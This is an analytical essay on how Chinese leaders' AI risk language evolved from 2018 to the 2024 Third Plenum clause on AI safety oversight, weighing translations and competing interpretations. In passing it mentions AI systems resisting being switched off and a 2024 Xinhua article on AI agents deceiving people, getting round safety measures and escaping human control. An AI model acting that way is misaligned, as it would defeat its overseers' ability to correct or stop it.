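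Many other observers were unconvinced at the time, and AmCham China, the American Chamber of Commerce in China, listed their reasons. The programme left the design of most regulations open, and Beijing had not kept some earlier commitments. Above all, giving markets a truly decisive role would require the leaders to give up more control of the economy than observers thought they could accept.

The later history of the technology sector supports this last objection. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the state set up an average of 238 new government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. After 2017 officials directed this system towards AI and could pay for projects in inland regions that private investors avoided. Starting in 2020, the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and wrecked the private tutoring industry. State entities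 also took board seats in some technology companies. In this sector, then, the state kept a large role in deciding where capital went, and it intervened whenever it thought the stakes were high enough. However, one sector doesn't show how far markets advanced across the whole economy, and a competition fine like the one Alibaba received is compatible with a market economy.

### One pledge that needed a law

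"Decisive role" is too vague for anyone to say exactly when the leaders have fulfilled it. It is easier to check whether the legislature has passed a tax law. The 2013 Third Plenum's reform plan included a commitment to legislate for a tax on home ownership, which China had discussed since 2003.

In February 2017 a vice-minister, Lu Kehua, said work on the property tax law would speed up. Within about two weeks a spokeswoman for the legislature said it had no plan to consider a bill that year, because the tax affected "a wide range of interests". Radio Free Asia's *China Cancels Property Tax Plan* takes both statements from Xinhua. The plenum's 2020 deadline then passed. *Property Tax Gets No Mention in China's 2021 Legislative Program* (Chen, 2021) reports that the new five-year plan again promised progress on the law, without a date, and that the legislature again left the law out of its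 plan for the year.

The prospects for a real estate tax looked best in October 2021. Xi wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, that China should "actively and steadily" promote the legislation and carry out trials properly, as Fortune (2021) reported. A week later, according to Peking University's *Comparative Study of International Experiences in Real Estate Tax*, the legislature's Standing Committee authorised the State Council to try out the tax in selected regions. An analyst could now cite a plenum, a five-year plan, a signed article by Xi and a formal legal act.

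The government shelved the expansion less than five months later. *China Holds Off On Property Tax Pilot Expansion* (Guerry, 2022) cites the state news agency's announcement that the existing trials would not expand that year. The Diplomat (2022) noted that the premier's annual report to the legislature did not mention property reform. In September 2023 the legislature published a five-year programme of 130 laws and amendments, and Caixin Global (2023) found no property tax among them.

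The leaders may still have wanted the tax. By 2022 the large developer Evergrande had defaulted and property investment was falling, so a new charge on housing could have made a serious crisis worse. But the crisis doesn't explain the delays before 2021. The spokeswoman's remark in 2017 probably explains them better. A 2018 study cited by Peking University put home ownership in China at 83 per cent, so the law would have imposed a cost on most households.

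For outsiders, the annual legislative programmes were more informative about the tax than the leaders' statements. The 2021 and 2023 programmes showed that no bill was coming, even though the five-year plan and Xi's article gave reason to expect one.

### Comparing the two

Xi's phrase on development and security at first had only his personal authority behind it. The Central Committee took six years to back it in economic policy, and newspapers then repeated it a huge number of times. The "decisive role" of markets had the Central Committee's backing at once, and the 2013 Decision also had an enforcement group and a deadline. Leaders also kept repeating the promise of a property tax. The cases differ in how much people stood to lose from compliance. An official could honour the formula on development and security by describing existing work in new terms, and security agencies gained influence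 from it. A property tax law would have taken money from people whose support the Party needs.

The history of the formula mainly concerns how long a leader's wording may take to become Party policy, while the property tax concerns what happens after a plenum has agreed. The tax is therefore the closer comparison for an AI clause in a plenum Decision, though the comparison has limits. Rules on AI safety would fall on a small number of companies, not on most households, so they may meet less resistance than a housing tax. On the other hand, the 2013 reformers named a particular law that outsiders could look for, and the drafters of the 2024 AI clause did not.

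These two cases do not show how often plenum pledges are fulfilled. Analysts write about the security formula because it eventually prevailed and about the property tax because it keeps being delayed, so neither is a typical pledge. To estimate the overall rate, a researcher would have to list every measure in a Decision before knowing the results, set a date, and record what had happened to each one by then. The 2013 programme had 60 points, many containing several promises. Rosen's nine areas and proposed measures were a start on such a record, but his 2014 assessment covered only the first year of a programme meant to run until 2020.

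## AI phrases before the plenum, 2018 to 2023

When the Central Committee adopted its AI clause in July 2024, Chinese leaders had been making short statements about AI risks for almost six years. An analyst who does not know these statements can easily mistake an old phrase for a new concern. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI must be "anquan, reliable and controllable". In 2021 an expert committee wrote that AI must always stay under human control, and Xi included the same demand in a diplomatic initiative in October 2023. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to develop 通用人工智能, which may or may not mean "artificial general intelligence", and to guard against risks.

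### "Anquan, reliable and controllable"

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. The State Council had published a national AI plan the year before, and the lecturer, Gao Wen of Peking University, sat on a committee formed to help carry it out. *Translation* (2018), by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, gives the full readout in English.

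Most of Xi's speech was about growth and competition. He said that faster AI development would help China gain the initiative in global technology, and he wanted its core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He turned to risk near the end of the last paragraph, after health care, smart cities and policing. He asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks in the development of AI", to safeguard the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI was anquan, reliable and controllable. He then called for research on legal, ethical and social issues.

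DigiChina translated *anquan* as "secure", while an English report on the Chinese news site DBW (2018) translated it as "safe". When Xi repeated the phrase in 2025, the editor of DigiChina's *Forum* accepted either translation.

The history of the word "controllable" supports Sheehan's view that the leaders meant national security and sovereign control over AI. According to Carnegie Endowment analysts, Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American spying strengthened an existing Chinese campaign for "secure and controllable" technology. Graham Webster told the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that Chinese officials and analysts contrasted such systems with those of American companies. In 2015 Beijing suspended rules on bank technology after American objections. But "secure and controllable" was back in draft rules for insurers in October 2015, according to The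 China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). Brookings (2021) cites officials at the industry ministry who stressed that foreign networks tend not to be "controllable". So an official who heard Xi in 2018 had good reason to think first of dependence on foreign suppliers.

The readout fits Sheehan's "sovereign control" reading less well. Xi had already dealt with dependence on foreigners in the passage on core technologies. In the later sentence he spoke of risks from developing AI and put the people's interests beside national security. Six weeks earlier he had written to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) reports that he listed law, security, employment, ethics and governance as areas where AI raised new issues. He probably had a similar mixture in mind at the study session. Sheehan has good grounds for saying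 that the phrase did not show concern with the technical safety of AI systems, but "sovereign control" may be too narrow a description of what it covered.

Gao's later work offers the best argument for a more hopeful reading. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. It argued that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed people, and that without enough countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan treats the paper as notable because of Gao's standing with the government. The Politburo may have heard an early version of the argument at Gao's 2018 lecture, but the paper came out three years later, and Xinhua printed nothing of what he told the leaders. In July 2024 he was still describing AGI as a distant possibility.

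The 2018 phrase shows that the leaders had noticed some risk in AI four years before ChatGPT. It also gives a rough idea of their priorities, since Xi spent nearly the whole speech on development. But it does little to show which danger worried him. A sceptic would add that the Party had wanted "secure and controllable" computers in banks, and nobody takes that as evidence that it feared losing control of them to the machines themselves.

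### "Always under human control"

The human-control phrase is more specific, and it began at a much lower level of government. China's science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance in February 2019, and the committee published eight principles that June. Sheehan (2023) translates one of them as "secure/safe and controllable" in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. A longer document, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, followed on 25 September 2021 and included the demand that AI always be under human control. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, told the South China Morning Post that the norms were the Chinese government's first detailed statement on AI ethics and that it had previously offered only high-level principles.

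Sheehan calls the phrase the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering Chinese policy. He adds that the norms were soft law from one ministry and did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. According to *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishment.

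The rest of the sentence makes the phrase look less like a warning about runaway machines. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes it as a list of things that people must be able to do:

- make their own decisions with full autonomy;
- choose whether to accept a service provided by AI;
- withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time;
- suspend the operation of an AI system at any time.

The committee said the purpose of this list was human control. Someone worried about loss of control would notice the last item, because a system that resists being switched off is a standard example of the danger. But the second and third items are closer to consumer protection. They would apply to a customer who wants to speak to a person instead of a chatbot, or to a phone user who no longer wants to be shown videos.

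Binding rules from the same months support the consumer reading. In August 2021 regulators published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, and issued the final version in December. It gave users the right to turn off such recommendations and to receive an explanation when an algorithm had a major effect on their interests. The draft came out a month before the norms, so the committee cannot have inspired it. Both groups were probably responding to the same public complaints about apps. Sheehan summarizes this regulation, the 2022 rules on deepfakes and the 2023 draft on generative AI, and mentions no requirement to keep advanced systems from escaping control.

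In March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued a joint opinion on ethics in science and technology, which named AI, the life sciences and medicine as areas of particular concern. The opinion was based on a draft from the science ministry, which had also set up the expert committee. This shows that the ministry could get its work on ethics adopted at the top, but not that the leaders had adopted the committee's language on human control.

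Xi took up the experts' wording in October 2023, when he introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Under one of its eleven points, organisations doing research and development should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan argues that this made the wording a principle endorsed by the top leadership.

The phrase also no longer appears alongside users' rights in the Cyberspace Administration of China's text of the initiative. The duty falls on developers, who are also to make AI more explainable and predictable and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The same point calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk. Engineers would take these steps to keep a powerful system under control, so the 2023 version fits the loss-of-control reading better than the 2021 version did.

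The experts who worked on the original norms had similar worries by then. Xue Lan, an influential scholar of technology policy, chaired the committee that wrote them. In the month Xi introduced the initiative, Xue and the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned in a paper that unchecked AI could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Xue may have held this view in 2021 or come to it after ChatGPT, as many people did. There is also no public record of whether Xi's drafters copied the committee's wording or chose an obvious phrase themselves.

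The phrase gained authority when Xi used it, but he was presenting it to foreign governments. The Central Committee did not adopt the initiative, which gave no orders to Chinese officials. Even the phrases on development and security that Xi had used at home took six years to appear in the Party's main economic documents. By the end of 2023, human control was a position that China was willing to defend abroad under Xi's name, but an analyst could not yet call it an instruction to the bureaucracy.

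The initiative also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Both complaints fit American limits on chip exports. It called for equal rights to develop AI and a larger voice for developing countries. A sceptic would say that a sentence on human control helped China look responsible while it argued against the export limits, and required no concession. No government wants AI outside human control, and a Party that insists on controlling the internet has its own reasons to like the phrase.

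That objection is strong against treating the initiative as proof of fear, but weaker against the more modest claim that Chinese officials had language to describe loss of control and that Xi was willing to use it. Of the three phrases, this one is the best evidence of which risk the leaders meant. It also provides a little evidence about China's willingness to cooperate, because Xi offered it as a common principle for all countries and supported United Nations discussions about an international institution to govern AI. However, he did not offer to let anyone check whether Chinese developers were following the principle.

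### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. The official English readout, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), has one sentence on AI. Officials were to attach importance to developing "artificial general intelligence", foster a good environment for innovation, and remain "on high alert against risks".

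The Chinese sentence is milder than Xinhua's English version, so quoting only the English would make the leaders sound more alarmed than they did in Chinese. The last clause, 重视防范风险, means roughly "attach importance to preventing risks". The Politburo used the same verb, 重视, for developing the technology, so the two halves of the sentence carry equal emphasis. Heide translates the clause this way in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*.

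Translators also have to choose an English term for 通用人工智能, which literally means "general-use artificial intelligence". Heide says they render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. To many Western readers, the first suggests a machine that equals or surpasses people at almost everything, while the last could describe ChatGPT. The risk the Politburo mentioned might well be loss of control if it meant the first, but false information and leaked data are at least as likely if it meant the last.

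Xinhua's translation is the best evidence for reading the term as "artificial general intelligence", because it is the official one. Some Chinese readers understood it the same way. In a note to investors published on the day of the meeting, a Chinese brokerage glossed the term as AGI and described machines that think like people. But the brokerage applied it to a fairly ordinary industrial prospect, discussing how such technology would link up factories and household devices and recommending smart cars and smart homes as investments.

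Translators at CSET usually prefer the more modest meaning. In a note to CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with a leading Chinese AI scientist, the translator explains that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI rather than a machine that resembles human cognition. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policies, quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This is the closest thing to an official definition, but it doesn't settle which meaning was intended. "Autonomy" implies more than a chatbot, but the definition doesn't require the system to match a human.

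Officials had also used the term "AGI" loosely before 2023. Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, mention a 2019 article in the newspaper of China's top prosecutors about who is to blame when an "AGI robot" commits a crime, and an "AGI Innovation Park" that Beijing's city government began to fund in 2021. Officials who gave a business park that name were probably not using the term as a Californian AI laboratory would.

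"General-purpose AI" is therefore the safer translation of the April sentence. The Politburo was discussing industrial policy just after a general-purpose chatbot had attracted worldwide attention, and it could want such a chatbot made in China without having a theory of superhuman machines. The term's meaning is still disputed. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, argues that AGI in the strong sense is a top priority for the Party. Early in 2026, readers of an online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, had the same argument about the term in the new five-year plan.

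### What "risks" meant in April 2023

Analysts disagreed about the mention of risk from the start. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported that the leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about AGI. The brokerage read the same sentence mainly as a promise of government support. Irene asked in a heading whether Xi was a "doomer", but did not claim to know what the Politburo meant by preventing risk and left the question open pending later events.

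The sentence's position supports the brokerage's reading. It comes at the end of a paragraph on modernizing industry, directly after electric vehicles, charging points and power grids. The Politburo discussed what it called risks in "key areas" in a separate paragraph on small banks, unfinished housing and local government debt, which does not mention AI. "Preventing risks" is also a stock expression in economic readouts, and the same text uses a version of it about the economy as a whole.

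Regulators' actions give a better clue to the kind of risk. On 11 April, seventeen days before the Politburo meeting, the Cyberspace Administration published strict draft rules for generative AI, which dealt mainly with false or forbidden content. If a Politburo member read anything official about the dangers of chatbots that month, it was probably about such content.

Within weeks of the meeting, the city government of Beijing, where many of China's leading AI companies are based, published two detailed plans. They mostly addressed shortages, with proposals to pool and subsidize computing power, which the city called an urgent need, and to collect better training data. For oversight, independent non-profit bodies were to develop tests for AI models, and regulators were to carry out anquan (here, content security) assessments of models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those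 that could influence public opinion at scale.

Heide noticed one exception to this pattern. The city wanted more research on aligning models with human intentions (人类意图对齐), which he describes as a critical pillar of safety research at some leading Western companies. This could be a sign that local officials had begun to think about loss of control. But the city also had a commercial reason to support the research, because a company can't sell a model until it does what users intend.

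The April sentence is most useful for judging how risk ranks against development. The Politburo named development first and put the subject under industry, but still thought risk deserved a mention. Because the readout attributes the sentence to the meeting and not to Xi alone, it also shows that the leadership as a body had noticed some danger. The city's plans suggest that action at home might consist of a good deal of support for developers and a smaller amount of testing. A sceptic would say that Chinese leaders rarely promote anything without mentioning risk, so officials would have expected the clause.

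The next statement came about a month later and was harder to dismiss as routine economic language. Heide quotes Xi as calling for "a raised level of AI safety governance". The Los Angeles Times headline, *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023), used "security" instead. The article also mentioned a statement, signed that week by Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and hundreds of others, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Xi may have shared some of the signatories' fears, as readers could easily suppose, but the article's main evidence for this was that the two statements had come out in the same week.

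## The 2024 Third Plenum clause on AI safety oversight

Until the summer of 2024, Chinese leaders' remarks on AI risk appeared mostly in speeches, meeting readouts and a diplomatic initiative. At the Third Plenum that July, the Central Committee included a clause on AI safety in its Decision. The twelve-character clause is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, officially translated as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". It forms the second half of a sentence that begins with cybersecurity.

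AI safety had come up at this level before. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, notes that the plan for 2021–2025 briefly mentioned "accelerating AI safety technology innovation". The Central Committee was now asking for regulation rather than new technology.

### Twelve characters and their translations

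| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 建立 | establish | institute |
| 人工智能 | artificial intelligence | artificial intelligence |
| 安全 (anquan) | safety or security | safety |
| 监管 | supervision and regulation | oversight |
| 制度 | system, set of rules | systems |

Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." This is clumsier than the official translation, but it shows more clearly where the Party's translators made choices.

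The first choice in translating the clause was to render anquan as "safety". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that translators of some earlier documents had used "security". The Chinese word had not changed, so the different English words don't show that the leaders' concern had shifted from hackers to dangerous machines. In the same paragraph as the AI clause, the translators rendered anquan as "security" for networks, "safety" for workplaces, food and drugs, and "biosafety and biosecurity" for biology. They seem to have used the usual English term for each subject, and by 2024 the usual term for AI was "AI safety".

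Other translators used both "safety" and "security". Interpret: China, a translation project run by the think tank CSIS, published part of an official study guide to the Decision, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. In that translation, the heading of the entry on this clause has "AI safety", but the first line below it has "AI security regulatory system". The translation also calls Britain's AI Safety Summit the "AI Security Summit". The official translation's choice of "safety" is therefore some evidence of how the Party wanted foreigners to understand the clause, but hardly any evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

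"Oversight" makes the clause sound gentler than it does in Chinese. The Decision uses the same four characters, 监管制度, in a passage on online platform companies, which ChinaTalk prints in both languages. There the official translators wrote of a system for "routine regulation". Chinese officials had watched regulators stop Ant Group's listing and fine Alibaba, so they probably understood the characters to mean rules that regulators enforce.

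The Decision's Chinese wording does not necessarily imply a new agency, because a 制度 can be a set of rules and procedures that existing offices run between them. Zhang and Li (2025), economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, repeat the Decision's words in the Chinese title of their paper, but their English title, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, seems to refer to a new agency.

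The clause's verb, "establish", deserves more attention than it has received. In item 51 of the Decision, where the clause appears, the drafters used it only for AI. For every other subject, they wanted to "improve", "refine", "bolster" or "strengthen" something that already existed. In a separate line on generative AI, which China had regulated since 2023, they wrote "improve" (完善). Apparently they did not think the existing rules for chatbots amounted to a regulatory system for AI safety/security. This modestly supports the view that they wanted more than content security, although anyone drafting a reform programme always has some reason to present work as new.

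### The company it keeps

Item 51 comes under Section XIII, on national security. Its official English title refers to "public security governance", which can mislead, because elsewhere in the Decision "public security organs" are the police. The item is about hazards to the public, in this order:

1. major emergencies and disaster relief;
2. workplace accidents and who is liable for them;
3. food and drug safety;
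4. biosafety and biosecurity;
5. cybersecurity;
6. AI safety/security.

The line on generative AI is three sections earlier, in the part on culture. It follows a sentence on managing the media and online public opinion, and the same item ends with the protection of minors online.

Sheehan concludes from this arrangement that the safety clause appears to concern large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that it does not refer to the Party's worries about what generative AI produces, since the drafters dealt with those separately.

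His first conclusion is the stronger one. The drafters addressed content under a separate heading and with different verbs, so anyone who thinks the safety clause is also mainly about content has to explain why they raised the same problem twice. The officials who later write the rules could still include content in them.

The clause's position in the item is better evidence of concern about harm to the public than of concern about large-scale harm, because the other subjects in the item do not all involve catastrophes. Bad medicine or an unsafe factory usually harms a limited number of people, and governments deal with such dangers through licences, inspections and liability. If the drafters thought of AI as they think of medicines, they may have wanted officials to test products before sale, which would be sensible even if no AI system could ever cause a disaster.

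The AI clause shares its sentence with a provision on cybersecurity. The drafters may have paired them because both involve computers. In that case, anquan could mean protecting AI systems from intruders and leaks, as Bloomberg's translation, "AI security supervision system", suggests. Sheehan also notes the cybersecurity provision, but calls it vague and gives more weight to the rest of the item.

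An optimist could point instead to biosecurity, which comes two places before AI. A dangerous pathogen can spread after people lose control of it, and the item calls for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in that field. The drafters did not use these terms for AI. Xi did so only in April 2025, when he spoke of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which is why both Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* and ChinaTalk found his later words much more specific than the plenum's.

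The clause's position is some evidence that it is not mainly about lost jobs or unethical experiments. The Decision has an item on employment and a phrase on ethics in its passage about scientific research, and drafters with those concerns could have mentioned AI there but did not. But the Party's own explanation of the clause begins with those same subjects.

### What the Party told its officials

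The study guide gives the most direct explanation of the clause. Two publishers compiled it, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. The guide has only 100 questions for the Decision's 300 measures, so many measures presumably share a question or have none. Question 97 deals with the AI clause alone, so the compilers evidently thought officials needed to know about it.

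The compilers give three reasons for the new system. The first is the speed of AI development. They say AI may change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. They expect deep effects on government, economic security, social stability and even global governance, and they want regulators to act in advance to reduce the risks.

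The second reason is economic. The compilers call AI an engine of high-quality growth, but they want officials to develop and govern at the same time, learning from cases where countries developed first and governed later. They warn of safety/security risks that are "difficult to foresee" (难以预料) and tell officials to look for gaps or blind spots in every "disruptive innovation". They also reject crude growth that sacrifices anquan.

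Their third reason is China's place in the world. They note that the United States has AI standards, the European Union has regulations and Britain held a summit. They say China should take part in global governance and lead it. They then object to "small yards with high fences" (小院高墙), a common Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions, and ask all parties to share more technology.

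The entry does not mention an AI system that people cannot stop, or one that helps somebody make a weapon. The closest passages are the remark about unforeseeable risks and a sentence saying that AI is tied to the destiny of all mankind. Someone who already worries about loss of control can easily find that idea in both, but an official who had never heard of it would not learn it from this entry.

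The compilers do not mention censorship, false information or ideology either. "Social stability" could cover all of these, since Chinese officials use the term broadly. But if the leaders had meant the clause mainly as a content security measure, a publisher under the Propaganda Department would have had good reason to tell officials so. This omission is therefore better evidence than most omissions, and it supports Sheehan's first conclusion.

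The entry gives much less support to his second point. It does not compare AI to disasters, tainted food or disease. It explains the new clause by repeating what Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 about potential risks and AI that is "anquan, reliable and controllable", so it does not clarify which danger he meant in that speech.

Two smaller details in the Party guide help to judge how settled the subject was. Question 95 lists sixteen fields of national security, from politics and territory to space and the polar regions. AI is not among them, although the list is open-ended and Question 97 calls AI an important part of the whole. The guide also says that 通用人工智能, represented by large models and generative AI, has made a breakthrough. In the Politburo's sentence of April 2023, the term could mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A little over a year later,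 the guide was using it for technology that already existed, which favours the more modest translation, "general-purpose AI".

An article in the *People's Daily* came closer to Western discussions of frontier AI risk. Sheehan writes that it appeared in the weeks after the Decision, stressed the potential dangers of large models, and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". Sheehan's interpretation is more natural than reading "controllability" as independence from foreign suppliers, the sense it can have for chips, because that sense does not fit well with a call for research into frontier safety.

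He calls the article an op-ed, which would rank below the paper's editorials and commentator articles. An article of that rank shows that editors at the Party's main newspaper thought it reasonable to associate frontier safety with the Decision, but not that the Decision's drafters did.

The internet regulator associated the Decision with more familiar problems. On 12 August Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, told Xinhua what the plenum meant for his field. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that he discussed stronger Chinese models and more computing power first, then the use of AI in various industries, and only then safety/security. He wanted standards for testing and emergency response, and measures to prevent leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property.

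Zhuang's examples are the best official evidence for reading the clause as mainly about content and data, but his job may have shaped them. The interview was about cyberspace governance, which is also the title of the item containing the generative AI line, so he may have been explaining that line more than the safety clause. His agency also had years of experience with the problems he named, and the head of an agency that hopes to run a new system is likely to describe it as an extension of the agency's existing work. On the other hand, testing and emergency response would suit almost any danger, including the gravest.

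Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, who was close to the drafting, later made comparisons that fit Sheehan's reading. *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms*, a July 2024 client note from the political research firm Hutong Research, lists him as a vice-chair of the drafting group, alongside Wang Huning and Cai Qi. Concordia AI reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car and called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger with a large impact. He also wanted governments to learn from the United Nations' work on nuclear security and biosafety.

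Nuclear and biological dangers are clearly large-scale public harms, and few people were better placed than Ding to know what the Decision meant. But he was speaking to foreigners six months after the Decision, and he had helped supervise the drafting of 300 measures, with no public record that he gave any thought to the one on AI safety oversight.

State media also published plainer descriptions of loss of control in 2024. On 17 July, while the plenum was still in session, Xinhua published an article on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Concordia AI, the article covered the danger of agents deceiving people, getting round safety measures and escaping human control. In November the *People's Daily* gave a page to three expert essays on AI oversight. One described the risk that many agents together could behave unpredictably, for example by causing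 a sudden stock market crash, and that agents could manipulate people's emotions. Neither publication explained the clause, and Xinhua's could not have, because the Decision was not yet public. But they show that a Chinese official in 2024 could read about loss of control without looking for foreign or dissenting sources.

### Why the summaries of the explainer differ

Three English-language accounts describe the official explanation differently. Sheehan wrote that an "official explainer" referred broadly to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not explicitly name the frontier risks common in Western discussions. Concordia AI wrote that a Party study guide emphasised that development must not sacrifice safety, and called for forward-looking prevention. In a talk called *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng said the explanation referred approvingly to European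 AI legislation, the safety summits and some American standards.

These three accounts almost certainly describe the same document, though one makes it sound vague, one stern and one cooperative. Each accurately summarises a different part of it. Sheehan's three risks appear together in the guide's first reason, Concordia AI's points come mainly from the second, and the foreign laws and summits are in the third.

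The omissions matter. Concordia AI's version leaves out the list of jobs, ethics and privacy, so a reader may take "safety" to mean something graver. The guide's sentence on growth is also narrower than the summary suggests. The guide rejects 粗放增长, economists' term for growth that comes from adding inputs instead of using them better. An official could agree and still want rapid growth in AI, provided it was orderly. Ng's account leaves out the complaint about fences and the appeal to share technology, which appear in the same paragraph as the foreign examples. Sheehan's summary leaves out the strongest language in the entry, the warning about unforeseeable risks.

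The Decision contains none of the foreign references. The guide, a textbook for officials, cited European law as evidence that other countries were regulating AI too. Someone who heard Ng's talk without knowing the guide could believe that the Central Committee had praised that law.

### Four published readings

Concordia AI reads the clause with the most confidence. In its review of 2024, it writes that the plenum raised AI safety oversight to a national priority and treated AI as a national security and public safety concern, alongside biological security and natural disasters. Ng calls the clause one of the strongest public signals that the top of the Chinese system is concerned about AI safety, though she adds that it is not yet clear how officials will carry it out. She is a senior programme manager at Concordia AI, so the two readings are not independent.

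Their best argument is the type of document the clause appears in. A study session readout mainly reflects what Xi wanted to publish, whereas the Decision went through months of review before the Central Committee adopted it as a body. It is therefore clearer evidence than any earlier Chinese text that the leadership as a whole had noticed some danger from AI.

"National priority" is harder to defend. ChinaTalk finds four mentions of AI in the fifty pages and says that AI was not a central focus. Apart from the safety clause, the mentions concern AI as a strategic industry, the management of generative AI, and cooperation with the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. A single mention can still bind officials, as the *Study Times* noted in 2012, but half a sentence among 300 measures does not show that anyone ranked AI safety near the top. Many English speakers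 will also take "concerned about AI safety" to mean concerned about catastrophe. Ng's sentence is true if it means that the leaders worried about some harm from AI, but it is unproven that they worried about catastrophe.

Sheehan became less certain of the clause's meaning within about five weeks. ChinaTalk quotes his first reaction on social media, in which he called the clause the clearest indication so far that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership and that the leaders intended to act. He added, "Big deal, imho." In late August he still thought that the clause was significant and that the Party was planning to do something. But after comparing it with the explainer and the *People's Daily* article, he concluded that it was still unclear which risks the Party had in mind and how it would deal with them.

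China Media Project wrote in September 2024 that the Decision showed AI safety moving rapidly up the Party's agenda, and that Politburo members and prominent scientists had recently acknowledged that AI could have disastrous effects on humanity. It linked the safety clause to the line on generative AI, describing the new system as in line with the goal of managing that technology better. The drafters did not make this link. They placed the two lines three sections apart, and a reader who knows them only from this account would not see the evidence Sheehan relies on.

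China Media Project had a reason to connect them, however. It was introducing TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists content and loss of control together. The Decision treats the two subjects separately, but the officials who write rules to implement it may combine them.

Hutong Research came to the most sceptical conclusion. In its note of 22 July, the day after the Decision came out, it told clients that Beijing continued to see AI governance "from a content-centric lens". The only evidence it cited from the Decision was the line on generative AI and the surrounding material on propaganda and public opinion. It did not mention the safety clause, so the note is an incomplete summary of what the Decision contains on AI, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a rival interpretation of that clause.

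The argument behind the note is still worth considering. Hutong Research points out that China built a sophisticated system for controlling online content before generative AI arrived, and that its success led regulators to treat AI the same way. The 2023 rules on generative AI retain elements of the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Party also has long experience of managing public speech, so its leaders can imagine the political consequences of an unpredictable chatbot more easily than other dangers. If this is right, the drafters may have meant anquan broadly, but the agencies may still produce mostly content controls because that is what they know how to do. Zhuang's interview fits this prediction well.

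The note also suggests that the clause was not prominent. Professional readers of Party documents went through the whole text and wrote about tax, land and finance in detail. They gave AI five paragraphs but did not mention the words that excited specialists in AI safety. They were working quickly and for investor clients, but a measure that the leaders wanted everybody to see would have been hard for them to miss.

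Sheehan's later reading fits the evidence best. The clause makes it very likely that the leadership had accepted AI as a safety/security problem in its own right, and it shows that content was not the main concern. The clause's position in the document makes it reasonable to guess that the leadership was worried about large-scale harm to the public, but the study guide does not confirm this. The clause is also compatible with worry about loss of control, but nothing in it implies that worry.

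### Slogan or assignment

It would help to know whether the clause launches a tifa (an official formulation) or assigns a piece of work. Analysts should watch who repeats a tifa, but for an assignment, repetition matters much less than whether anyone does the work. Wang's four signs of a tifa give a mixed result for this clause.

The clause easily meets the test of authority, since the Central Committee adopted it. It also reached the officials concerned through a guide that two Party publishers compiled on how to understand and carry out the Decision.

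The evidence from verbatim repetition is less clear. The guide repeats the clause word for word in each of its three reasons, and Zhang and Li put it in the title of their article, which a university journal ran in a series on studying the spirit of the plenum. But people usually copy the name of a task when they write about it. Nothing suggests that an official would get into trouble for saying "AI supervision rules" instead, as they might for shortening a true tifa.

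Unlike many tifa, the clause also does not pair two aims. The drafters paired "development and management" in the line on generative AI but called only for regulation in the safety clause. The guide adds that officials must coordinate development and security. Zhang and Li go further and present the new system as a first step in releasing new momentum for economic growth.

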